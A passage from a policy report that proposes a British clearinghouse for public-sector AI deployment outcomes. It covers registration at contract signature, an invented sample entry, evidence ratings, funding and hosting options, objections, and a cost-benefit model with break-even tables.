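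Old evidence also stays relevant for as long as people use the old product. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 health organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1, almost three years after its replacement came out. The 2021 study was still relevant to the organisations using version 1. The lack of evidence on version 2 was a more serious problem. Wong and colleagues published the first independent test of it across several health systems in February 2026, so for more than three years hospitals chose it with very little outside evidence.

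### Is the evidence worth keeping?

Sceptics of a clearinghouse can argue that evidence about AI goes out of date too quickly to be worth storing. A trial and its review take many months, and by then the supplier has moved on, as ministers said of several pilots that the British government closed. The clearinghouse would fill up with careful studies of products that are no longer sold. Worse, a buyer might reject a good new version because the old one was rated poorly.

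This is true of one kind of content, a ranking of products by accuracy. Such a ranking might be out of date within a year, and a clearinghouse that offered little else would not be worth its cost.

The argument that a new model makes old results out of date is weaker for forecasts of what an agency will gain, because those forecasts were already uncertain. In the example of the ten services, a new service could expect to save between −9 and 29 minutes. Suppose that a new model typically changes the true saving by five minutes in either direction. Including that variance widens the range only slightly, to about −13 to 33 minutes. If the services had differed by a standard deviation of only two minutes, the change of model would have widened the range from 5–15 minutes to roughly −3 to 23, and the old evidence would have lost most of its value. Old evidence therefore loses the most value where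 results used to carry over well between agencies. Where agencies differ a great deal, finding out why is more useful than having the latest model's score.

Those reasons mostly concern the agency, which changes more slowly than the software. A new model does not make a laboratory return blood counts sooner or remove the work of connecting to an old records system. Training staff will cost nearly as much, even if the licence fee falls. Any tool that looks for rare events will still produce mostly false alarms unless its specificity is extremely high. Staff behaviour is harder to predict. Officers who check every note this year may stop once a better model makes fewer mistakes, and each remaining mistake would then be more likely to reach the file.

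The sepsis model is a single case with two versions, and it predicts one condition from a fixed set of records. A language model that drafts letters, answers questions and summarises meetings can change in more ways at once. The case for keeping lessons about implementation is therefore a reasonable inference, which researchers could test by repeating a few trials of office tools after the supplier changes the model.

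An agency can update part of a result without repeating the whole trial. The probation service could keep 300 recordings, with consent, and notes that an officer has corrected by hand. When the supplier changes the model, staff would run the new one on the same recordings and count the notes with serious errors. A test of this size would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% of notes to 15%, but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 7%. It also could not show whether officers had become less careful, so the service would still need to watch a few of them at work.

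## A design for an AI outcomes clearinghouse, and what it would be worth

A service that retests its note-writing tool after a model change learns something every other buyer of the tool needs to know, but no rule requires the service to tell them. This design is for Britain, which already has a registry of government evaluations, a proposal for a clearinghouse, and a new procurement law that does some of what a clearinghouse would do. Each part of the design addresses a failure of an earlier clearinghouse, register or pilot.

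### Registration at contract signature

A public body would register each AI deployment on the day it signed the contract, when it has the most bargaining power over publication. The entry would list the task, the main measure, the comparison and the date the result was due. For the probation service's note-writing tool, that date might be six months after signing.

That date would still apply even if the service dropped the tool after five weeks. The service would report whatever it had measured and pick a reason for stopping from a short list: poor results, cost, a better product, lost funding or an instruction from above. Redbox and the other three pilots that the government closed in the spring would each have left such a record.

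British law already has a similar requirement for large contracts. *Guidance: Contract Performance Notices*, the government's guidance on the Procurement Act 2023, explains that an authority signing a contract worth more than £5 million must generally set and publish at least three performance indicators. It must rate the supplier against the three most important ones at least once a year and when the contract ends, on a scale from "good" to "inadequate".

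A buyer of AI would learn very little from these notices. The note-writing tool costs £54,000 a year for 200 officers, about a hundredth of the threshold. The authority rates the supplier against a target, not an alternative, so a tool that saved the promised two minutes would be rated "good" even if ordinary dictation software saved more. The authority can also change which indicators it reports from one year to the next, and framework agreements are exempt.

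Value thresholds are a particular problem for AI. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with officials who had worked with AI purchasing rules in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One city had filmed and analysed parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood without a full procurement process, because the study covered a single square and cost too little to require one. A welfare case-management system used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims, but it escaped scrutiny because nobody had set out to buy AI. Most of Brazil's government AI is built in-house and never goes through procurement. The duty to register should therefore have no minimum value. For in-house tools, it should start when they are first used on real cases, and contracts should require suppliers to tell the agency when they add AI to a product it already has.

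Requiring agencies to report does not ensure that they do. US federal agencies must assess the contractor on their larger contracts, and since 2002 a shared database has made the assessments available to other federal buyers. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2009) found assessments for only 31% of the contracts that needed one in 2007. The Air Force had filed 47% of its assessments and Homeland Security 13%. Some officials blamed a lack of accountability and of tools to show managers which assessments were late. GAO (2014) reported that compliance rose from 32% in April 2013 to 49% a year later, by which time the White House's procurement office had set targets. JD Supra reports that the share of assessments the Defense Department filed on time rose from 21% in 2008 to 74% in 2016, though the department's inspector general could not say why and found that officials still applied the rating rules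 inconsistently.

The clearinghouse should therefore list overdue results by agency on its front page, with the name of the official responsible. The Treasury could refuse to consider a department's next AI bid while any of its results were overdue. The penalty has to apply to the next bid because a department that has dropped a pilot won't be asking for a renewal that the Treasury could refuse.

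The existing Evaluation Registry could hold the clearinghouse's entries. The Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires central departments to register an evaluation no later than the first round of data collection. If a department repeatedly fails to do so, the task force refers it to the statistics regulator and the Treasury's spending teams. The requirement doesn't cover pilots that nobody evaluates, and most agencies and other public bodies are only encouraged to take part. The exemptions follow freedom of information law, including those for policy-making and commercial interests, so the Home Office could probably have kept its asylum evaluations out. To include AI deployments, the registry would need a trigger other than an evaluation, coverage of more public bodies, and no exemption for results that are merely unwelcome.

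### A sample entry

The entry below is invented. It shows what the probation service might file after the trial described in earlier sections.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | "NoteWriter" 4.2, released December 2025 |
| Task | Drafts a case note from the audio of a meeting |
| Site | One probation service with 200 officers, which volunteered |
| Dates | Registered 12 January 2026; result due 12 July; filed 3 July |
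| Baseline | 100 officers, chosen by lot, typing notes by hand: 30 minutes a meeting |
| Outcome | 100 officers with the tool: 24 minutes, a saving of 6 (plausible range 2.6 to 9.4) |
| Checking | Officers read every draft and corrected one in five; the 24 minutes include this |
| Errors by group | Notes with a serious error: 2% without an interpreter (5 of 250), 8% with one (4 of 50); typed notes, 2% (6 of 300) |
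| Cost | £270 per officer a year, plus £60 once for training: £3.67 per hour saved in the first year |
| Evaluator | University team paid by the service; the supplier could comment but not edit |
| Strength of evidence | Strong, one site |
| Expiry | June 2027, or when the supplier changes the model |

Across all 300 checked notes, the tool's error rate is 3%, close to the 2% for typing. A service with many non-English speakers needs the row for interpreters, which shows four errors in 50 notes. The true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, so that service should check a larger sample of its own before buying.

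The entry has an expiry date because models change. After June 2027 it would stay on the site, marked as describing an old version, because the figures for typing and checking would still be useful. The service could extend the date by running the new model on its stored recordings.

Where an agency had no figure, the entry would read "not measured", which in the baseline row would itself be a warning to buyers. Bridgespan, an American non-profit consultancy, similarly recommended that social policy clearinghouses show costs, timelines and target populations, and state plainly what they do not know.

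Suppliers can answer a form truthfully and still mislead. Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways of satisfying the text of one AI purchasing checklist while defeating its purpose, and most of the ways it found involved reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a supplier could truthfully report that a system for predicting reoffending is equally accurate for black and white defendants, even if its errors overstate the risk posed by black defendants and understate the risk posed by white ones. Trained reviewers would have to ask which groups an entry left out and which kind of error it counted. Such reviewers are scarce, which is a reason to employ them in one place instead of expecting every council to find its own.

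### Two marks instead of one grade

GAO auditors asked 121 contracting officials why they did not rely more on the American database. Most doubted that its information was reliable and found it hard to judge whether it was relevant to their purchase. A single grade could not address both problems, so the clearinghouse would give two, one for reliability and one for relevance.

The mark for strength of evidence would depend only on how the agency had measured the result. A randomised comparison with few dropouts would count as strong evidence, and a comparison between groups shown to be alike at the start would count as moderate. Before-and-after figures and users' own estimates would count as weak. The clearinghouse should take its thresholds from an existing body, such as the What Works Clearinghouse, because a new rating scale would add to the confusion that existing ones cause. The result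 would appear beside the mark as a number with a range. If a well-run trial found that a tool produced no saving, the clearinghouse would show strong evidence of no saving, and readers could tell that tool apart from an untested one.

The similarity mark would depend on the reader's own service. An official would answer a few questions about how staff do the job now, how common the cases are, which records system they use and which version the supplier is offering. The site would mark each answer as the same as the trial, different or unknown. If officers already dictate their notes, the official would see "different" beside the baseline, with a link to any entry from a service that also dictated.

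Officials left to judge similarity themselves may look at the wrong things. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events to choose between hypothetical school programmes. The policymakers would accept a 6.4 percentage point smaller gain in enrolment if the evaluation came from their own country. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than that. Yet in Vivalt's earlier comparisons, the region of the world made little difference to results. The site should show the country, but put the baseline and workflow above it. Once it had enough entries, staff could check which questions helped predict results and drop the rest.

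### Mistakes and results

The clearinghouse would also run a confidential channel for mistakes and near misses, modelled on NASA's scheme for pilots, and publish summaries of the reports.

Agencies could use the confidential channel to bury bad results. Registration makes it easy to decide which results must be public. If an agency said at signature that it would measure something, the figure is published. Events that nobody planned to measure, such as a threat recorded in the wrong man's file, can be reported in confidence. If several reports describe the same fault, the staff could add it to what the next trial has to count.

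### Evidence on the purchasing form

Since few officials visit a clearinghouse, its comparisons should appear on forms they already have to complete. The government's AI purchasing system gives public bodies access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to Beyond the Vote. A buyer who chose "meeting notes" there would see the tools side by side, with the time saved, the range, errors by group, the cost per hour saved and both marks. One row would show the present method, and another would show ordinary dictation software if someone had tested it. Parker wants a centre to ask first whether AI is the best way to solve the problem, and a list of only AI products would assume that it is.

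Each row should also name an official who has used the tool and will take calls about it. In a national survey of American school leaders, reported in Smith, Benge and colleagues' *Leveraging Evidence to Procure Educational Products That Work*, the most influential sources were other leaders in the district and the teachers who would use the product. Only 14% of the leaders said district research staff helped evaluate products, and 4% said outside researchers did. Bridgespan recommended linking clearinghouses to a network of peers, but warned that the network would need a pilot so that the busiest peers were not overwhelmed. Limiting each official to a few calls a month would help.

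In the same survey, 67% of leaders cited a routine review as a reason to look for new core teaching materials, more than cited any other reason. The purchasing system could send the buyer the comparison 90 days before a contract expires, because renewal is already a scheduled review and agencies change an existing routine more readily than they start a new one.

Budget approval would be the other place. Minnesota's budget office already rates the state's programmes and publishes the ratings in an inventory, and 30 states used the federal definition of evidence in their AmeriCorps grant applications in 2023, according to Results for America's *Resources to Support Implementation*. Britain could require officials asking for AI money to attach the comparison and explain in a sentence or two any choice that went against it, while still letting them buy the tool.

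Putting evidence on the form ensures that officials see it, but not that it affects their decisions. Agencies considered contractors' past performance in all 62 US purchases that GAO reviewed, but many officials said it rarely decided the award, which usually depended on cost or the supplier's technical approach.

### Money, data and control

The What Works Clearinghouse lost nearly all its contracts in a day because one department paid for everything. An AI clearinghouse should have at least three sources of funding, so that losing any one would not close it. A levy of 0.5% on £500 million of public AI contracts would raise £2.5 million. A Treasury grant fixed for five years and subscriptions from councils and health bodies could supply the rest.

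Suppliers would pay the levy indirectly, through the price of their contracts, but they should not pay for reviews of their own products. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many bodies that assess AI are small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. For costly or risky systems, the clearinghouse could also choose the evaluator, so that the choice isn't left to the supplier or to a project team proud of its work. A September 2026 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which a neutral clearinghouse would assign auditors.

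All records should be free to download in a machine-readable format, so that a university could quickly put them back online if the clearinghouse closed. Board members should serve fixed terms, and most should come from the agencies that use the ratings. The board should publish without seeking ministers' approval. Current suppliers and the owners of pilots could give evidence to the board but not sit on it.

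### Three possible hosts

| | What Works Centre | Ministry repository | Federation of agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand entries | None of its own | Strong over central departments | None; members volunteer |
| Freedom to publish bad results | Good, if its funding is secure | Poor, because ministers own many of the pilots | Fair, though members may prefer to share in private |
| Skill in rating | Good at trials, but would need AI specialists | Uneven | Thin, but close to practice |
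| Reach into councils and agencies | Moderate | Weak | Good |
| Likely failure | Too few results arrive | It publishes only successes | Small bodies never measure anything |

A ministry-run clearinghouse would be the quickest to set up, since the government already has the AI Knowledge Hub and the Evaluation Registry. The registry shows what a ministry can do with a mandate. It had over 1,750 entries by June 2025, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Welcoming the new Evaluation Registry* (2025). But the public had to wait for access because the team lacked resources, Civil Service World reported in *Public site for government evaluations delayed due to resourcing issues*. The department in charge of the pilots runs the Hub itself and does not ask for measured results.

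A federation would reach the bodies that the registry leaves out. Kawakami and colleagues propose a version for American states and cities, in which a small central group of experts trains officials in each agency and gives them a place to share contracts and lessons. Agencies would not need the centre's approval for anything, so they should be willing to ask it for help. The specialist units that Zick and colleagues studied had trouble getting agencies to do that. But without any authority, the centre could not make a city publish a failed pilot.

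The best host is a What Works Centre that receives its entries from the Evaluation Registry. The Treasury would enforce the duty to file and the centre would rate the results, so no minister would control both a pilot and its rating. This split has a precedent in the registry itself, which the task force runs while the Office for Statistics Regulation, which is independent of ministers, pursues departments that publish evaluations late. A federation of councils, police forces and health bodies could act as the centre's local branches, helping small agencies with random assignment and counting errors. This arrangement is more complex than a single website and would probably take a year longer to set up.

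### Objections

Suppliers may sue, or claim that results are trade secrets. But under the procurement guidance, a supplier's performance against published indicators is unlikely to count as sensitive commercial information, and the bar for withholding details of a breach is high. Each AI entry's measure would be published when the contract is signed, so the same reasoning should apply. The clearinghouse would also be safer reporting that officers saved six minutes in a named trial than declaring a product good or bad.

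Suppliers do have a fair complaint about procedure. *Unfair by Design*, from PilieroMazza, a law firm that represents American contractors, argues that agencies can post their own account of events with little neutral oversight. The firm wants independent review, clear rules of evidence, enforceable deadlines and a temporary hold on disputed ratings. The clearinghouse could accept all four if the hold were short. A supplier might get 15 working days to point out factual errors, after which the entry would appear with the supplier's reply beside it. An open-ended hold would let a supplier contest a result until the product version it described was no longer on sale.

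Another way to placate suppliers would be to record only serious failures. PilieroMazza reports that drafts of the American defence act signed in December 2025 would have replaced subjective ratings of contractors with a focus on significant negative events, but Congress left the change out. Doing this for AI would turn a record of outcomes into another incident database, and agencies could not tell whether a tool had many recorded failures because it was bad or because it was widely used.

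Officials will object to the paperwork. If 2,000 deployments a year each took three days of staff time at £400 a day, reporting would cost public bodies £2.4 million a year, almost half the cost of the clearinghouse. Most of the fields would come from the contract or the tool's logs, and a low-risk tool with ten users could file a half-page entry with no trial. Agencies would have to report only what they measured, and those that measured nothing would say so.

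I worry more about false confidence than about paperwork. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, an account of Toma and Bell's experiments, notes that people were markedly more likely to feel certain of their answers after using the decision aids. That certainty is good only if the evidence justifies it. Suppose one tool saved six minutes in its trial and a rival saved two, each with 100 officers on either side. The four-minute gap has a standard error of about 2.4, so the true difference could be anything from nearly nine minutes in favour of the first tool to one minute in favour of the second. The site should rank tools only when the evidence shows a clear difference, and otherwise print "too close to call".

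Either vendors or departments could capture the clearinghouse. The Treasury panel that checks whether departments share the lessons of their pilots includes IBM and, as Dunton reports, Faculty, both of which sell AI services. The panel may do this well, but a company with government contracts should not decide what counts as a lesson. Departments are just as likely to pressure the clearinghouse, since they will have announced the pilots. Fixed funding and a right to publish are the main protections, and a published log of every request to change an entry would add to them.

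The last objection is that a poor rating, or no rating, would keep agencies from buying a useful tool. This would happen if the government let them buy only well-rated products, and the small firms that make up most of the 598 suppliers would suffer first. Agencies should therefore still be able to buy an untested tool, provided they introduce it in stages, with the order chosen at random, and report the result. These purchases would then produce the missing evidence. A supplier with a bad result could have a new version retested and the old rating moved to the product's history.

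### What it would be worth

The clearinghouse is worth having if it improves enough decisions to pay for itself:

net value = N × a × (c × g − w × h) − C

N is the number of decisions a year about buying, renewing or dropping an AI tool, and a is the share in which officials consult the clearinghouse. The chance that consulting it improves a decision is c, and g is the gain when it does. The chance that consulting it makes a decision worse is w, and h is the loss when it does. C is the annual cost of the clearinghouse.

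Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the values here are assumptions. Suppose officials make 2,000 decisions a year, and consulting the clearinghouse has a 10% chance of improving a decision by £100,000 and a 2% chance of making it worse by the same amount. Each consultation is then worth an average of 0.10 × £100,000 − 0.02 × £100,000, or £8,000. Consulting the clearinghouse for every decision would be worth £16 million, so at a cost of £5 million it would break even if officials consulted it for about 31% of decisions.

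The gain of £100,000 is plausible for a medium-sized agency. The better of the two note-writing tools compared earlier saved each officer 60 more hours a year and cost £120 more per officer. For 200 officers, that is 12,000 more hours and £24,000 in extra cost. If half the hours went to useful work worth £20 an hour, choosing the better tool would gain the agency £96,000 a year after the extra cost.

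The 10% chance of improvement may be too high. The Brazilian mayors' session achieved about that much, but it had a trusted host and a template to copy. American cities were only five percentage points more likely to adopt a message after a clearly positive trial than after other trials. If c is 5%, break-even rises to 83%.

| Change to one assumption | Share of decisions needed to break even |
|---|---|
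| None | 31% |
| Chance of improvement 5%, not 10% | 83% |
| Chance of harm 5%, not 2% | 50% |
| Gain £50,000, loss still £100,000 | 83% |
| Loss £300,000, gain still £100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 decisions a year | 63% |
| 4,000 decisions a year | 16% |
| Annual cost £2 million | 13% |
| Annual cost £7.4 million, including agencies' reporting time | 46% |

Changing both assumptions, to 1,000 decisions and a 5% chance of improvement, would make the clearinghouse lose money even if every official consulted it.

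A website alone would probably fail this test. About a third of American school districts had ever visited the What Works Clearinghouse, and far fewer would have done so for any particular decision. Showing the comparison on the purchasing form raises a to almost 100%, but officials who did not seek out the evidence will take less notice of it. The clearinghouse would still break even if c and w both fell to 31% of their assumed values, or about 3% and 0.6%.

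The formula uses an average gain, but the value of public purchases varies widely. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 decisions are worth £1.5 million each to get right and the other 1,900 are worth £26,000 each. The average is still about £100,000, but each consultation on a large decision is now worth £120,000. The clearinghouse would pay for itself if officials used it for 42 of the large decisions, about 2% of all decisions, and for nothing else. But large buyers may already have good evidence of their own. If the chance of improving their decisions were only 5%, each consultation would be worth £45,000, and consultations on all 100 large decisions would not quite cover the cost.

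The clearinghouse should therefore start with large decisions. The large projects that the Government Digital Service now favours include a national AI tutoring programme and AI diagnostic tools across the health service, and one bad choice on a project like these would cost more than the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse would lose money in its first years because it would contain little to read. If officials consulted it for 20% of decisions, with a 2% chance of improving the decision and a 0.5% chance of harming it, it would lose £4.4 million a year. A government that judged it after two years of this would close it. If it stayed open, use rose to half of all decisions and the other values reached their assumed levels, it would gain £3 million a year and recover its losses at the end of the fifth year.

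The formula leaves out some gains. Suppliers might improve a product whose errors were public, and agencies that must report a result might run better pilots. The formula also counts only the agency's financial losses as harm, although a poor benefits tool mostly harms claimants.

### A trial of the clearinghouse itself

The government could find out c and w by adding the comparison to agencies' purchasing forms in stages, while keeping the public website open to everyone. With 200 agencies, 100 chosen by lot would get the comparison in the first year and the rest in the second. In a comparable trial in the Dominican Republic, researchers randomly varied whether school officials received information on the evidence behind a national education campaign (AEA RCT Registry, *The Role of Evidence in Policy Adoption*).

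The trial needs a measure of a good decision. A panel that did not know which agencies had the comparison could judge whether each purchase was good value, given the information available at the time. The researchers could also record how many agencies renewed a tool after a bad result, and what agencies paid per user. Six months later, the outcome records would begin to show whether the agencies with the comparison had bought tools that saved more.

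Suppose the panel approves half the decisions in agencies without the comparison. If everyone who sees the comparison responds as assumed, the share approved in agencies that have it will be eight points higher, which is c minus w. Detecting that gap takes about 600 decisions on each side, or nearly 900 after allowing for similarity among decisions within an agency. At 2,000 decisions a year, one year is enough. If the trial tested only a website that 31% of officials consulted, the gap would shrink to 2.5 points, and the trial would need more than 6,000 decisions on each side, which would take over six years.

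The clearinghouse also needs a gap of roughly 2.5 points to break even. If the one-year trial showed a gap of eight points, the plausible range would be about 3 to 13, and the Treasury could extend the scheme with some confidence. If it showed three, the range would be about −2 to 8, and it would be unclear whether the scheme was worth its cost. The government should decide before the trial what it would do in that case. It could keep the second group of agencies waiting for another year, or continue the comparison only for the largest purchases, where a smaller improvement would still cover the cost.
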